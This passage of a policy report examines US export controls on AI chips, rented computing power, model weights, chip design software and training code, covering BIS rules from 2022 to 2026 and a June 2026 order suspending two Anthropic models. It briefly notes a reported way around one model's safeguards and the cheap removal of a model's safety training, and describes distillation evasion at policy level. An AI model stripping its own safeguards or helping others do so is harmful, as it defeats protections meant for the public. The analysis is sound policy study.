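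The act would give supply licenses a firmer legal basis and might let BIS extend them to data centers in the United States. It would not solve the practical problems of hidden owners and split orders, because it would not give BIS more information about who is using a chip.

Government agencies seem to have been divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually point out that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale reads this as evidence of a split. The split may also matter for enforcement, since BIS now has to decide the applications.

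### Burden, other chips and enforcement

The rule burdens many companies with no Chinese customers. Every supplier of advanced chips to foreign data centers has to ask about the data centers' customers, and every such data center has to be able to answer. A large cloud company already has lawyers and billing systems for this, but a small one may rent out its chips through resellers and not know who uses them. Katten advises lenders to check borrowers' compliance too, because a data center that loses a big tenant or its supply of chips may not be able to repay a loan.

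In the five newly controlled countries, the rule also favors American companies over local ones. A Malaysian data center company that wants 1,000 H100s has to wait for BIS to decide, while an American competitor there can have them delivered as soon as they are available. This makes sense if BIS trusts companies that it can easily punish, but local ministers might see it as protectionism, and the US government needs their help with inspections.

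Chinese developers who can't rent Nvidia chips will look for others. They could rent Huawei chips in China, or data centers in Southeast Asia could install them for Chinese customers. Either would give Huawei more revenue and experience, which is the main long-term argument against the rule. Huawei's small output will limit this switch for the next year or two. Data centers abroad that install Huawei chips also take a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might violate US export law.

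A developer could also turn to smuggled chips. The rule makes renting harder at a time when Nvidia's new monitoring and the Chip Security Act may also make smuggling harder. Without these measures against smuggling, much of the new limit's effect might have been to move chips from Malaysia to China.

Since location checks don't help against renting, enforcement depends mostly on records that foreign companies keep. The best evidence is in the data center's bills, which show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, and in the bank records that show who paid. BIS can't simply demand these records from a data center in Kuala Lumpur, as it could from one in Virginia. It can ask for them as a condition of a license, and it can refuse further chips to a data center that won't cooperate. The threat of refusal is strong against a company that wants to grow but weak against one that already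 has 10,000 H100s and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

The Commerce Department has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export law. Malaysia could lose far more from reduced trade with the United States than from the loss of a few data center customers, so the threat may achieve what BIS's own inspectors could not. But carrying it out would also punish companies that have nothing to do with AI chips, and the department would first need evidence that a government had tolerated the evasion rather than failed to notice it.

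## Export controls on trained models

A license for chips or rented computing power restricts who can train a large model, but it does not stop a company in Shanghai from using a model that someone else has trained, if the company can get a copy of the weights. For that reason, Muehlhauser proposed "software export controls" in 2023. By software he meant mainly frontier models, not the programs that developers use to build them. He paired the controls with strict security requirements for developers' computers, buildings and staff, starting during training, because export licensing does not prevent theft.

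### Weights, publication and answers

Export law applies very differently depending on whether a developer sends a model's weights to a particular customer abroad, publishes them for everyone, or keeps them and sells the model's answers over the internet.

Sending the weights is the closest to an ordinary export. The customer gets a file and can run, alter or copy the model without the developer's help. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a model with 100 billion weights, or 200 gigabytes, in under three minutes.

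Publishing gives the same file to everyone, including people in restricted countries, but it usually takes the file out of export law altogether.

When a developer sells access to a model through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on its servers. The developer can refuse a question, close an account or withdraw the model. Under the reasoning in BIS's old advice on rented computing power, using a model through an API is not an export of the model, though an answer could contain controlled technology, such as a weapon design.

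### The control of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written only one export control aimed at model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, 2025), meaning models with unpublished weights and both civilian and military uses. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an intelligence assessment that AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model could give them step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting advice for making a biological weapon.

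The new control number was 4E091, whose E means that BIS classed weights as technology, not software. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists three exclusions:

- Models whose weights were already published.
- Closed models built on a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
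- Closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the last exclusion could raise the threshold automatically. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would no longer need a license. Controlling a model achieves little when the public can download a better one. But the number of operations is a rough measure of quality, so an inefficient open model could have exempted much better closed ones from the license requirement.

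The threshold could also miss efficient models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, if its 2.79 million GPU-hours ran at 40 percent of peak speed. A closed model of the same quality, trained as efficiently, would have used only 4 percent of the operations needed to reach the threshold. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

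#### Allied companies and secure storage

Exporting covered weights to any destination required a license. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports a presumption of approval for the 18 allies and partners in the rule's first tier and a presumption of denial for everyone else.

A license exception allowed companies based in the United States or one of the 18 countries to receive covered weights without a license anywhere outside the restricted countries, if they stored the weights securely. A French company could therefore have run an American model in its own data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company there would have needed a license and probably not received one.

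The security conditions in AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), show how BIS expected weights to leak. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, vet staff with access, and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. An interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer only a few well-defined functions, such as answering questions.

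Transferring a 200-gigabyte model over six months requires about 13 kilobytes per second. The chatbot on the 250-chip pod in the earlier example sends out 500 kilobytes of text per second, enough to transfer the whole model in less than five days. A speed limit alone therefore can't protect a busy service, and BIS was right to also restrict what the interface could do.

#### Weights trained abroad

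BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States. It extended the rule on foreign goods made with American equipment, in effect treating a foreign data center as a factory and the weights as its product. Weights above the threshold therefore fell under US law if the developer had trained them on AI chips subject to the EAR.

A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model on H100s with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a US license to send the weights to a partner in Malaysia, even if no American had worked on the model. Fine-tuning or compressing the model would not have removed the requirement. The provision would not have covered a model trained entirely on Huawei chips, though other US rules might have restricted the use of those chips.

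American cloud companies would have helped enforce the rule. BIS expected a company that helped a customer from outside the allied group train a covered model to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. But the rule did not prohibit selling a model's outputs. The conditions for approved data centers allowed API access unless the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS thus adopted the control on weights that Muehlhauser wanted, but not his limits on access.

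BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the control had no practical test.

### Why published weights are exempt

The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict publication because export law has a general exclusion for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It qualifies if it is posted on a public website, put in an open library or distributed freely at a conference. The exclusion also covers a manuscript or dataset that a researcher sends to a journal's reviewers intending to make it public.

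Most openly released models therefore need no export license. Once the rule applied, a developer that wanted to email covered weights to one engineer in Shanghai in 2025 would have needed a license, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. If the developer had put the same weights on a public website, the engineer could have downloaded them legally. The developer in Abu Dhabi could have avoided the license requirement in the same way, so the control gave some companies a reason to publish.

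The developer's terms of use may matter because the exclusion requires that people be free to redistribute the material. Mondaq notes that whether an open model qualifies can depend on its license. A model that anyone may download but not redistribute might not qualify.

BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a firearm. It could in principle add one for very large models, though opponents would probably argue that publishing weights is protected speech, as others have argued about source code.

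### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers had themselves begun to limit access to some models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In June the company released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against dangerous uses. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group.

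On June 12, within days of the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but called the problem narrow and contended that other models, including its older Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same software vulnerability.

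National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export powers on a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a license for something other companies may still do without one. Such a letter takes effect immediately, and Lawfare explains that BIS does not have to ask for public comment first. BIS has regularly sent these letters to chip companies about sales to China.

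#### Whether access is an export

The order relied on the theory that a foreign national who uses a model receives an export, or a deemed export if the user is in the United States. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Tech Policy Press pointed out that under this theory an export can occur even when both the model and its user are in the United States.

Others doubted that the theory applied. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that using a model through an interface isn't an export, and that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict such use, Gizmodo reports. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter named the two models but not any controlled information in their answers. A user has at most potential access to answers that a model has not yet written, and BIS has said that potential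 access is not a release.

These objections seem strong. A user of Fable 5 received text, not weights, and BIS's earlier advice on computing services also supported the objections. Control number 4E091, still in the regulations in June but not enforced by BIS, would not have answered them, since it covered only weights. Commerce could have made a better case for stopping particular answers, but it would have had to identify the controlled technology in them.

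No court settled the question. In late June, Commerce let listed organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A June 30 letter then withdrew the license requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. His statement explained little about what had changed, so other developers could not tell from it how to avoid a similar order.

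### What remained in December 2026

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, completely removed the export control on model weights. According to Holland & Knight, the rule deleted 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. It also removed the license exception for allied companies. Unpublished weights presumably now fall into the residual class EAR99, which usually needs no license, although the rules on embargoed countries and prohibited users still apply.

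| | January 2025 control | June 2026 order | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | License above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | License for two models | Usually no license |
| Publishing weights | Exempt | Not at issue | Outside export law |
| Selling answers abroad | Not prohibited | Blocked in practice for two models | Usually no license |

The rules on chips still apply to some models, such as those that a company trains for a Chinese customer in a foreign data center. These controls depend on where and for whom a developer trains a model, regardless of its capabilities.

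Commerce can still send another letter, so companies that build a model into their products have reason to keep an alternative ready, especially if their software automatically switches to the newest version. In June such companies lost access even if all their own staff were American.

### Four hard cases

**Stolen weights.** Suppose a spy copies a closed model from a developer in California and takes it to Shanghai. The spy has already committed a serious crime, so adding an export violation would deter little. The 2025 control's storage conditions could have helped more, but they applied to approved data centers and to allied companies holding weights abroad, not to the developer's servers in California. The control would also have kept the stolen copy under US law, so a data center in Malaysia that knowingly received it from Shanghai would have broken the rules.

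If a thief posts stolen model weights online, they could leave export control as soon as anyone can download them, on a literal reading of the law, because the definition of "published" does not specify who must do the publishing. The 2025 rule's exemption mentioned only "intentional" publication, but it left unclear whether a thief's intention would count. The answer would make little practical difference, because nobody could retrieve the copies.

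A hypothetical company in Singapore downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses another 10²⁴ to train it to attack computer networks, and sells the result privately. Its total training compute is slightly above that of the largest published model, so the company would have needed a license under the 2025 control if the control had not included an allowance for additional training. That allowance, counted as 10 percent of the original training, would have let the company add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations without a license, 20 times what it used.

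Since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, the allowance would have exempted nearly every fine-tuned open model. This would have spared thousands of harmless businesses from applying for licenses. But a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous, as the cheap removal of Llama 2 Chat's safety training showed. A control on fine-tuning would have to be based on what the fine-tuned model can do, and officials would rarely know that the model existed.

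**A small model trained on a large model's answers.** This is distillation, the reason Muehlhauser wanted limits on API access. Suppose a developer in Shanghai collects a million answers of 1,000 fragments each from a closed American model and uses them to train an open model with 8 billion weights. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each fragment, the training takes

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

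One H100 could do that training in about a day and a half. The small model might match the large one at the tasks the questions covered, but not at everything. No closed weights are transferred, and the new training uses about one two-millionth of the computation specified by the 2025 threshold.

Distillation is also hard to detect. If the developer spreads the million questions over 1,000 accounts and a month, that is about 33 questions per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might ask. The American company can look for accounts with similar questions or shared payment details, but a government normally sees none of this data and relies on accusations from companies, such as those American developers have made against Chinese ones. The three chip bills attached to the 2026 defense bill do not address distillation.

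The deemed-export rule fits a foreign employee better than a chatbot user, because an Indian engineer who works on a closed model's weights in San Francisco could copy them. BIS had classed weights as technology, so the 2025 control could have required a license for each such engineer, but Mondaq reports that permanent employees were exempt. The June 2026 order had no such exemption at first.

Nationality is a poor measure of the risk. A nationality test would have barred a British researcher with ten years at the company and admitted an American hired last week. Limiting how many people can copy the weights, and recording who does, would protect against employees of any nationality. Such a rule fits better with Muehlhauser's security requirements than with export controls.

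### Controlling a model before its release

The main argument for controlling model weights is that their release cannot be undone. An exported chip is in one place at a time, and BIS can inspect it or refuse its owner further supplies. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, thousands of people may have copies by the next day, and a license requirement introduced a week later would be useless. A government that wants to prevent this has to decide whether to restrict the model before it is released.

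By that standard, the biggest gap in the 2025 control was that it left developers free to publish their weights. Publication is the quickest way for a model to spread, and it is where the argument for control is strongest. Developers of closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons, so the control mostly required them to do so more carefully. Muehlhauser's separate proposal to license the development of frontier models would have let a government intervene earlier.

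Requiring permission to publish would hinder research. Outsiders can study an open model's weights, test it for flaws and adapt it without asking its developer. But most of this work uses models far smaller than the largest, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect it. The objection is much stronger against a rule that also covers fine-tuned models, which universities and small companies routinely produce.

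Foreign models limit the benefit further. If Chinese open models stay about half a year behind the leading American ones, blocking an American release would delay access to similar capabilities by only that long. The delay could still be valuable in cybersecurity if defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But critics cited by Gizmodo objected that the June order had cut off American cybersecurity professionals.

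Difficulty of detection is a stronger objection to controls on access than to controls on weights, because a developer can keep the weights on a few guarded machines, while a popular service has millions of users. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that criticized both the idea of the June order and its application, notes that services don't ask for customers' nationality when they sign up, that cheap software can disguise a user's location, and that an American could forward the answers abroad. Identity checks would make this harder but would reduce privacy and convenience for everyone else. The checks would be easier to justify for a few especially dangerous functions, such as finding exploitable software flaws, than for an entire general-purpose chatbot.

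## Export controls on chip design and training software

When Muehlhauser proposed software export controls, he meant trained models. But AI also depends on the programs that engineers use to design chips, the drivers and libraries that make the chips usable, and the code that trains the models. US law treats each of them differently:

| Software | Does US law control it? | Main entries | Exports that need a license |
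|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design tools | Some of them | 3D006, 3D992, 3D993 | Specified tools to certain countries or customers, including in China; almost any tool to a company on the Entity List |
| Drivers and libraries | Partly, with an unclear boundary | Software associated with 3A090 and 4A090 | Covered software to the same destinations and data centers as the chips |
| Training code | Rarely | Usually none, or EAR99 | Unpublished code to embargoed countries or prohibited users |

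### What chip design software does

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand. They describe what the chip should do, and design software turns the description into a layout that a factory can print. The industry calls this electronic design automation (EDA). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) outlines the main steps:

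1. Engineers write a model of how data moves between the chip's small internal stores and what the logic does to it on the way.
2. The software converts this model into a network of logic gates.
3. It places the gates, routes the wires between them and distributes the clock signal, while trying to save power and keep every signal on time.
4. It writes a file of geometric shapes, from which the factory makes the masks that print the chip.

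Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 70 percent of the market for chip design software, according to Jacobs in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens is a German company whose design software unit is based in the United States.

Newcomers struggle partly because the tools have to work with each factory's process design kit, a set of files describing the transistors the factory can make. A new supplier needs a factory willing to share its kit and a customer willing to design a chip with unproven tools. A mistake the software misses can delay the chip by months and require new masks costing millions of dollars. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean sell tools for parts of the process, but in 2025 designers of advanced chips in China still relied heavily on the big three.

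### Controls on the most advanced tools

In August 2022 BIS created entry 3D006 for tools that help design chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel on and off. In this newest type, the gate completely surrounds the channel, which gives better control of the current and makes the transistor easier to shrink. BIS considered this transistor design essential for chips at the 3-nanometer generation and beyond.

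The entry took effect on October 14, 2022. It covers tools "specially designed" for developing such chips, if they either turn the engineers' model into the final layout or optimize power or timing. Exporters need a license to send them to China and many other countries, but not to close allies such as Japan and Germany. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on the control in December 2021. Their agreement makes it harder for suppliers in other member countries to take over the customers these exporters lose.

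It can be hard to tell which tools are "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips, as BIS admitted, because a program may optimize timing for several types of transistor. BIS asked companies which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around chips.

The entry also doesn't cover the software needed to design many AI chips. Nvidia's H100 and B200 use an older type of three-dimensional transistor, so a company in Shanghai could lay out a similar chip without using any software controlled under 3D006. 3D001 covers software specially designed to develop chips controlled under 3A090, but general-purpose design tools don't meet that condition.

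In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on software for three other techniques:

- Entry 3D992 includes tools for packaging several chips together in one device.
- Entry 3D993 includes design tools for multipatterning, in which a factory prints a fine pattern in several passes because its machines cannot print it in one.
- The same entry covers computational lithography, which adjusts the masks to compensate for distortions in printing.

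These controls respond to workarounds that Chinese factories can use when they cannot buy the newest lithography machines. With multipatterning, a factory can make advanced chips on older machines, though the extra passes take time and increase the risk of defects.

### License keys, updates and copies

Unlike a shipped chip, a chip design tool usually depends on its supplier to keep working. When the tool starts, it checks for a license on a server on the customer's network. The server holds a key from the supplier that lists the permitted tools and an expiry date. After that date, the tools won't open until the supplier issues a new key.

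The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024) gives a software key the same classification as the software it unlocks. If a chip designer in Shanghai buys design software that needs no export license and BIS later adds the designer to the Entity List, the designer keeps its copies, but the supplier needs a license to renew the key. An export license for the software also covers its keys, but not upgrades.

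BIS called this a clarification of its rules. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) describes it as an expansion, since the older text covered only information that decrypts software or technology. A clarification would imply that suppliers who renewed keys for a listed company before December 2024 already needed a license to do so.

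The regulation also covers keys for hardware. If Nvidia adopted the operating license that Petrie designed, each renewal would apparently need the same export permission as the chip. BIS could then stop renewals for a diverted chip without a new law. BIS cannot currently do this with the H100, which runs without such a key.

A determined thief can get around a license key by altering the design software to skip the check, although forging a key would require the supplier's private key. An ordinary computer will usually run the altered software, whereas an AI chip rejects altered firmware. A customer can also keep using an older version until its key expires, or indefinitely if the key has no expiry date.

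Stolen copies of chip design software become less useful as factories introduce new manufacturing processes. The design kit for a new process may require a newer version of the software, and someone with a stolen copy can't call the supplier when a layout fails. Copied software is therefore most useful for older processes that change little, and much less useful for the most advanced ones, where customers depend on support.

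Using a copied design tool also does not exempt the finished chip from US law. The Government Accountability Office's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* describes rules that cover foreign products made with certain American software. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used such a rule to restrict foreign factories from making chips that Huawei had designed with American tools.

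The November 2026 rule on remote access strengthened this control at the factory. National Law Review reports that shipping certain advanced chips to any destination now requires a license, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Even if the company in Shanghai stole every tool it needs, it might still be unable to have the chip made in Taiwan. It could use a factory in China, but Chinese factories have little capacity for advanced chips.

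### The letters of May 2025

In May 2025 the Commerce Department sent "is informed" letters telling Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and some smaller suppliers that they needed licenses to sell chip design software in China. It sent Anthropic the same type of letter a year later. Hawkins, in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*, describes the 2025 letters as part of a response to China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products from wind turbines to airplanes.

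The letters gave little detail about what the companies could still sell, and several suspended business in China while they waited for an explanation. About 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's came from China, so a long ban would have been expensive for them too.

About two weeks after the letters, Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the United States might ease some semiconductor controls. Under the trade agreement that followed, the United States promised to allow shipments of design software, ethane and jet engines if China sped up its approvals for critical minerals. The Commerce Department had withdrawn the license requirement by early July, less than six weeks after imposing it. Siemens restored full access for its Chinese customers, and the other two companies began to do the same.

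The suppliers' market share gave the US government leverage, but the six-week ban was too short to use much of it. If customers' license keys expired evenly over time, only about 4 percent of three-year keys, or about 12 percent of one-year keys, would have run out during the ban. Customers immediately lost technical support and the ability to make new purchases, but many could have continued designing chips with the tools they already had.

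The effect of the letters is also unclear. China agreed to speed up mineral exports, but Hawkins reports that the deal mainly returned both countries to terms they had reached in Geneva in May. The United States had also restricted ethane and jet engines, so the software controls were not the only pressure on China to agree.

China had found a countermeasure that hurt enough to bring the controls into trade talks, although American officials had traditionally treated such controls as non-negotiable national security measures. Some officials were relieved to give up the controls on design software if that protected the limits on Nvidia's chips, which they considered more important. Others thought the software controls were essential in their own right. Five months later, Trump loosened the chip limits too, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200.

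A ban that suppliers and customers expect to end soon is useful in negotiations but works poorly as a lasting security control. It gives Chinese designers a reason to buy domestic tools or keep unauthorized copies, but it ends before the lack of American software can set them back much. A permanent ban would hurt advanced chip design in China more, but it would also give Chinese suppliers a protected market and invite longer retaliation.

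### Cadence's sales to a military university

On July 28, 2025, the same month the license requirement ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The case concerned much earlier sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

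According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, which draws on the company's admissions, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied the university through an alias, Central South CAD Center. Employees installed design hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters.

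Cadence ended its Chinese subsidiary's business with the customer's alias in September 2020, after at least 59 illegal exports over five and a half years, or about one every five weeks. The employees who knew the customer's identity earned commissions on sales, and some hid that identity from the company's compliance staff. Cadence also agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely connected to the customer, and supplied Phytium with software until February 2021.

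Cadence agreed to penalties of nearly $118 million in the criminal case and over $95 million in the civil one. After each agency credited payments made to the other, the company owed a little over $140 million in total.

A supplier's control over keys and downloads depends on how well it knows the customer and whether it is willing to lose the sale. The same system also records who downloaded what, while a chipmaker rarely has comparable evidence about a server that a distributor resold.

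### Drivers and libraries

A chip also needs software to be usable, including a driver and libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices or exchanging data between chips. Nvidia's CUDA platform includes many such libraries, and AI developers have spent years writing programs that depend on it.

The chip rules clearly cover software specially designed to develop or produce controlled chips (entry 3D001) or the computers under 4A090 (entry 4D090). A driver helps someone use a chip rather than develop or produce one. Some related ".z" entries also cover software with encryption functions, so one part of Nvidia's software might need a license while another does not. The supplier normally has to classify each program itself.

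The November 2026 rule made this classification more important. Holland & Knight lists "associated software and technology" among the items subject to the limit on renting computing power to companies from restricted countries. If the data center near Kuala Lumpur broke that limit, a supplier that knew could need a license to send a covered software update, even if it shipped no more chips.

The open-source parts of Nvidia's driver fall outside export law under the exclusion for published material. Being free to download does not automatically qualify Nvidia's other software, because the company's terms restrict how people may redistribute much of it.

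An H100 that is already abroad would keep working if driver updates were withheld, because its current driver has no expiry date and would still run the programs it supports. The owner would miss security fixes and speed improvements, and might eventually be unable to run new AI software that requires a newer driver. But a customer anywhere could pass on the update, since the same file works on thousands of chips. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to tie each driver to an authorized chip, which would amount to an operating license.

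Cutting off CUDA would hurt Chinese developers more by making new Nvidia chips harder to use than by stopping old ones from working. It would also weaken the administration's argument for selling chips to China, because customers depend on Nvidia in large part because of its software. Developers who had to rewrite their programs anyway would have more reason to rewrite them for Huawei's chips.

### Training code

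Much of the code used to train AI models is public. Meta open-sourced PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models, and Nvidia has published code for splitting a large model across many chips. Anyone in China can legally download both.

Leading developers also have private code for running and repairing very large training jobs. This code is subject to US export law, but no control list entry specifically covers it, so it normally falls into EAR99. The control on model weights that BIS removed in November 2026 did not cover it either.

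BIS has shown that it can write a narrow control on training software. In January 2020 it restricted exports of programs specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar data. The control covered only programs with several specific features, including a graphical interface for selecting examples of an object. BIS made the control temporary and extended it more than once. A similar control on language models would have to distinguish frontier training code from the nearly identical code that students use on a few chips.

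### The precedent of encryption

The United States tried to control widely known code once before. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could get permission to export weaker products, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a Berkeley student cracked one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

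The rules led American companies to sell weaker versions of their products abroad, while foreign competitors could advertise stronger ones. But the rules were much less effective at containing the underlying methods. In 1994 the State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book containing printed encryption code, but not a disk with the same code. Anyone abroad could type the code in or scan the pages.

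Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. He argued that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a license to publish it was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do.

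A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for controlling a computer. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

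Bernstein's victory is therefore not a binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but accepted that national security could sometimes justify restrictions. A license requirement for publishing training code would face the same challenge, since AI researchers also publish code to explain their methods. A rule against selling private code to specified foreign customers would be more likely to survive in court, because it would not restrict publication.

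The practical obstacles to controlling training software may be greater than the legal ones. Officials could weaken encryption by shortening the key, but training code has no comparable setting. A company could sell a version limited to 1,000 chips, but any competent buyer with the source code could remove the limit. Chinese developers already have the public frameworks and write good training code of their own. A control on unpublished methods for running very large clusters would have the best chance of delaying them, though engineers would still take much of that knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

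### The threat of October 2025

On October 9, 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both starting November 1. He did not define critical software, which could have covered chip design tools, operating systems and the programs that run factories.

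Reuters reported later that month that the administration was considering restrictions on foreign goods that contained American software or were made with it. The administration already used this approach for some chips, and the new restrictions would have extended it to products from laptops to jet engines. They would also have hurt American software companies and foreign manufacturers that sell to China.

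The U.S. threat to restrict software was less immediate than China's threat to restrict rare earths. Chinese companies could have run most installed programs until their license keys expired, though they would have lost cloud services and support much sooner. Manufacturing uses up rare earths, so American manufacturers without large stocks would have had to cut production.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States did not impose the extra tariff or the software controls on November 1. The software provisions in BIS's November 2026 rule were far narrower, applying only to software associated with controlled chips.
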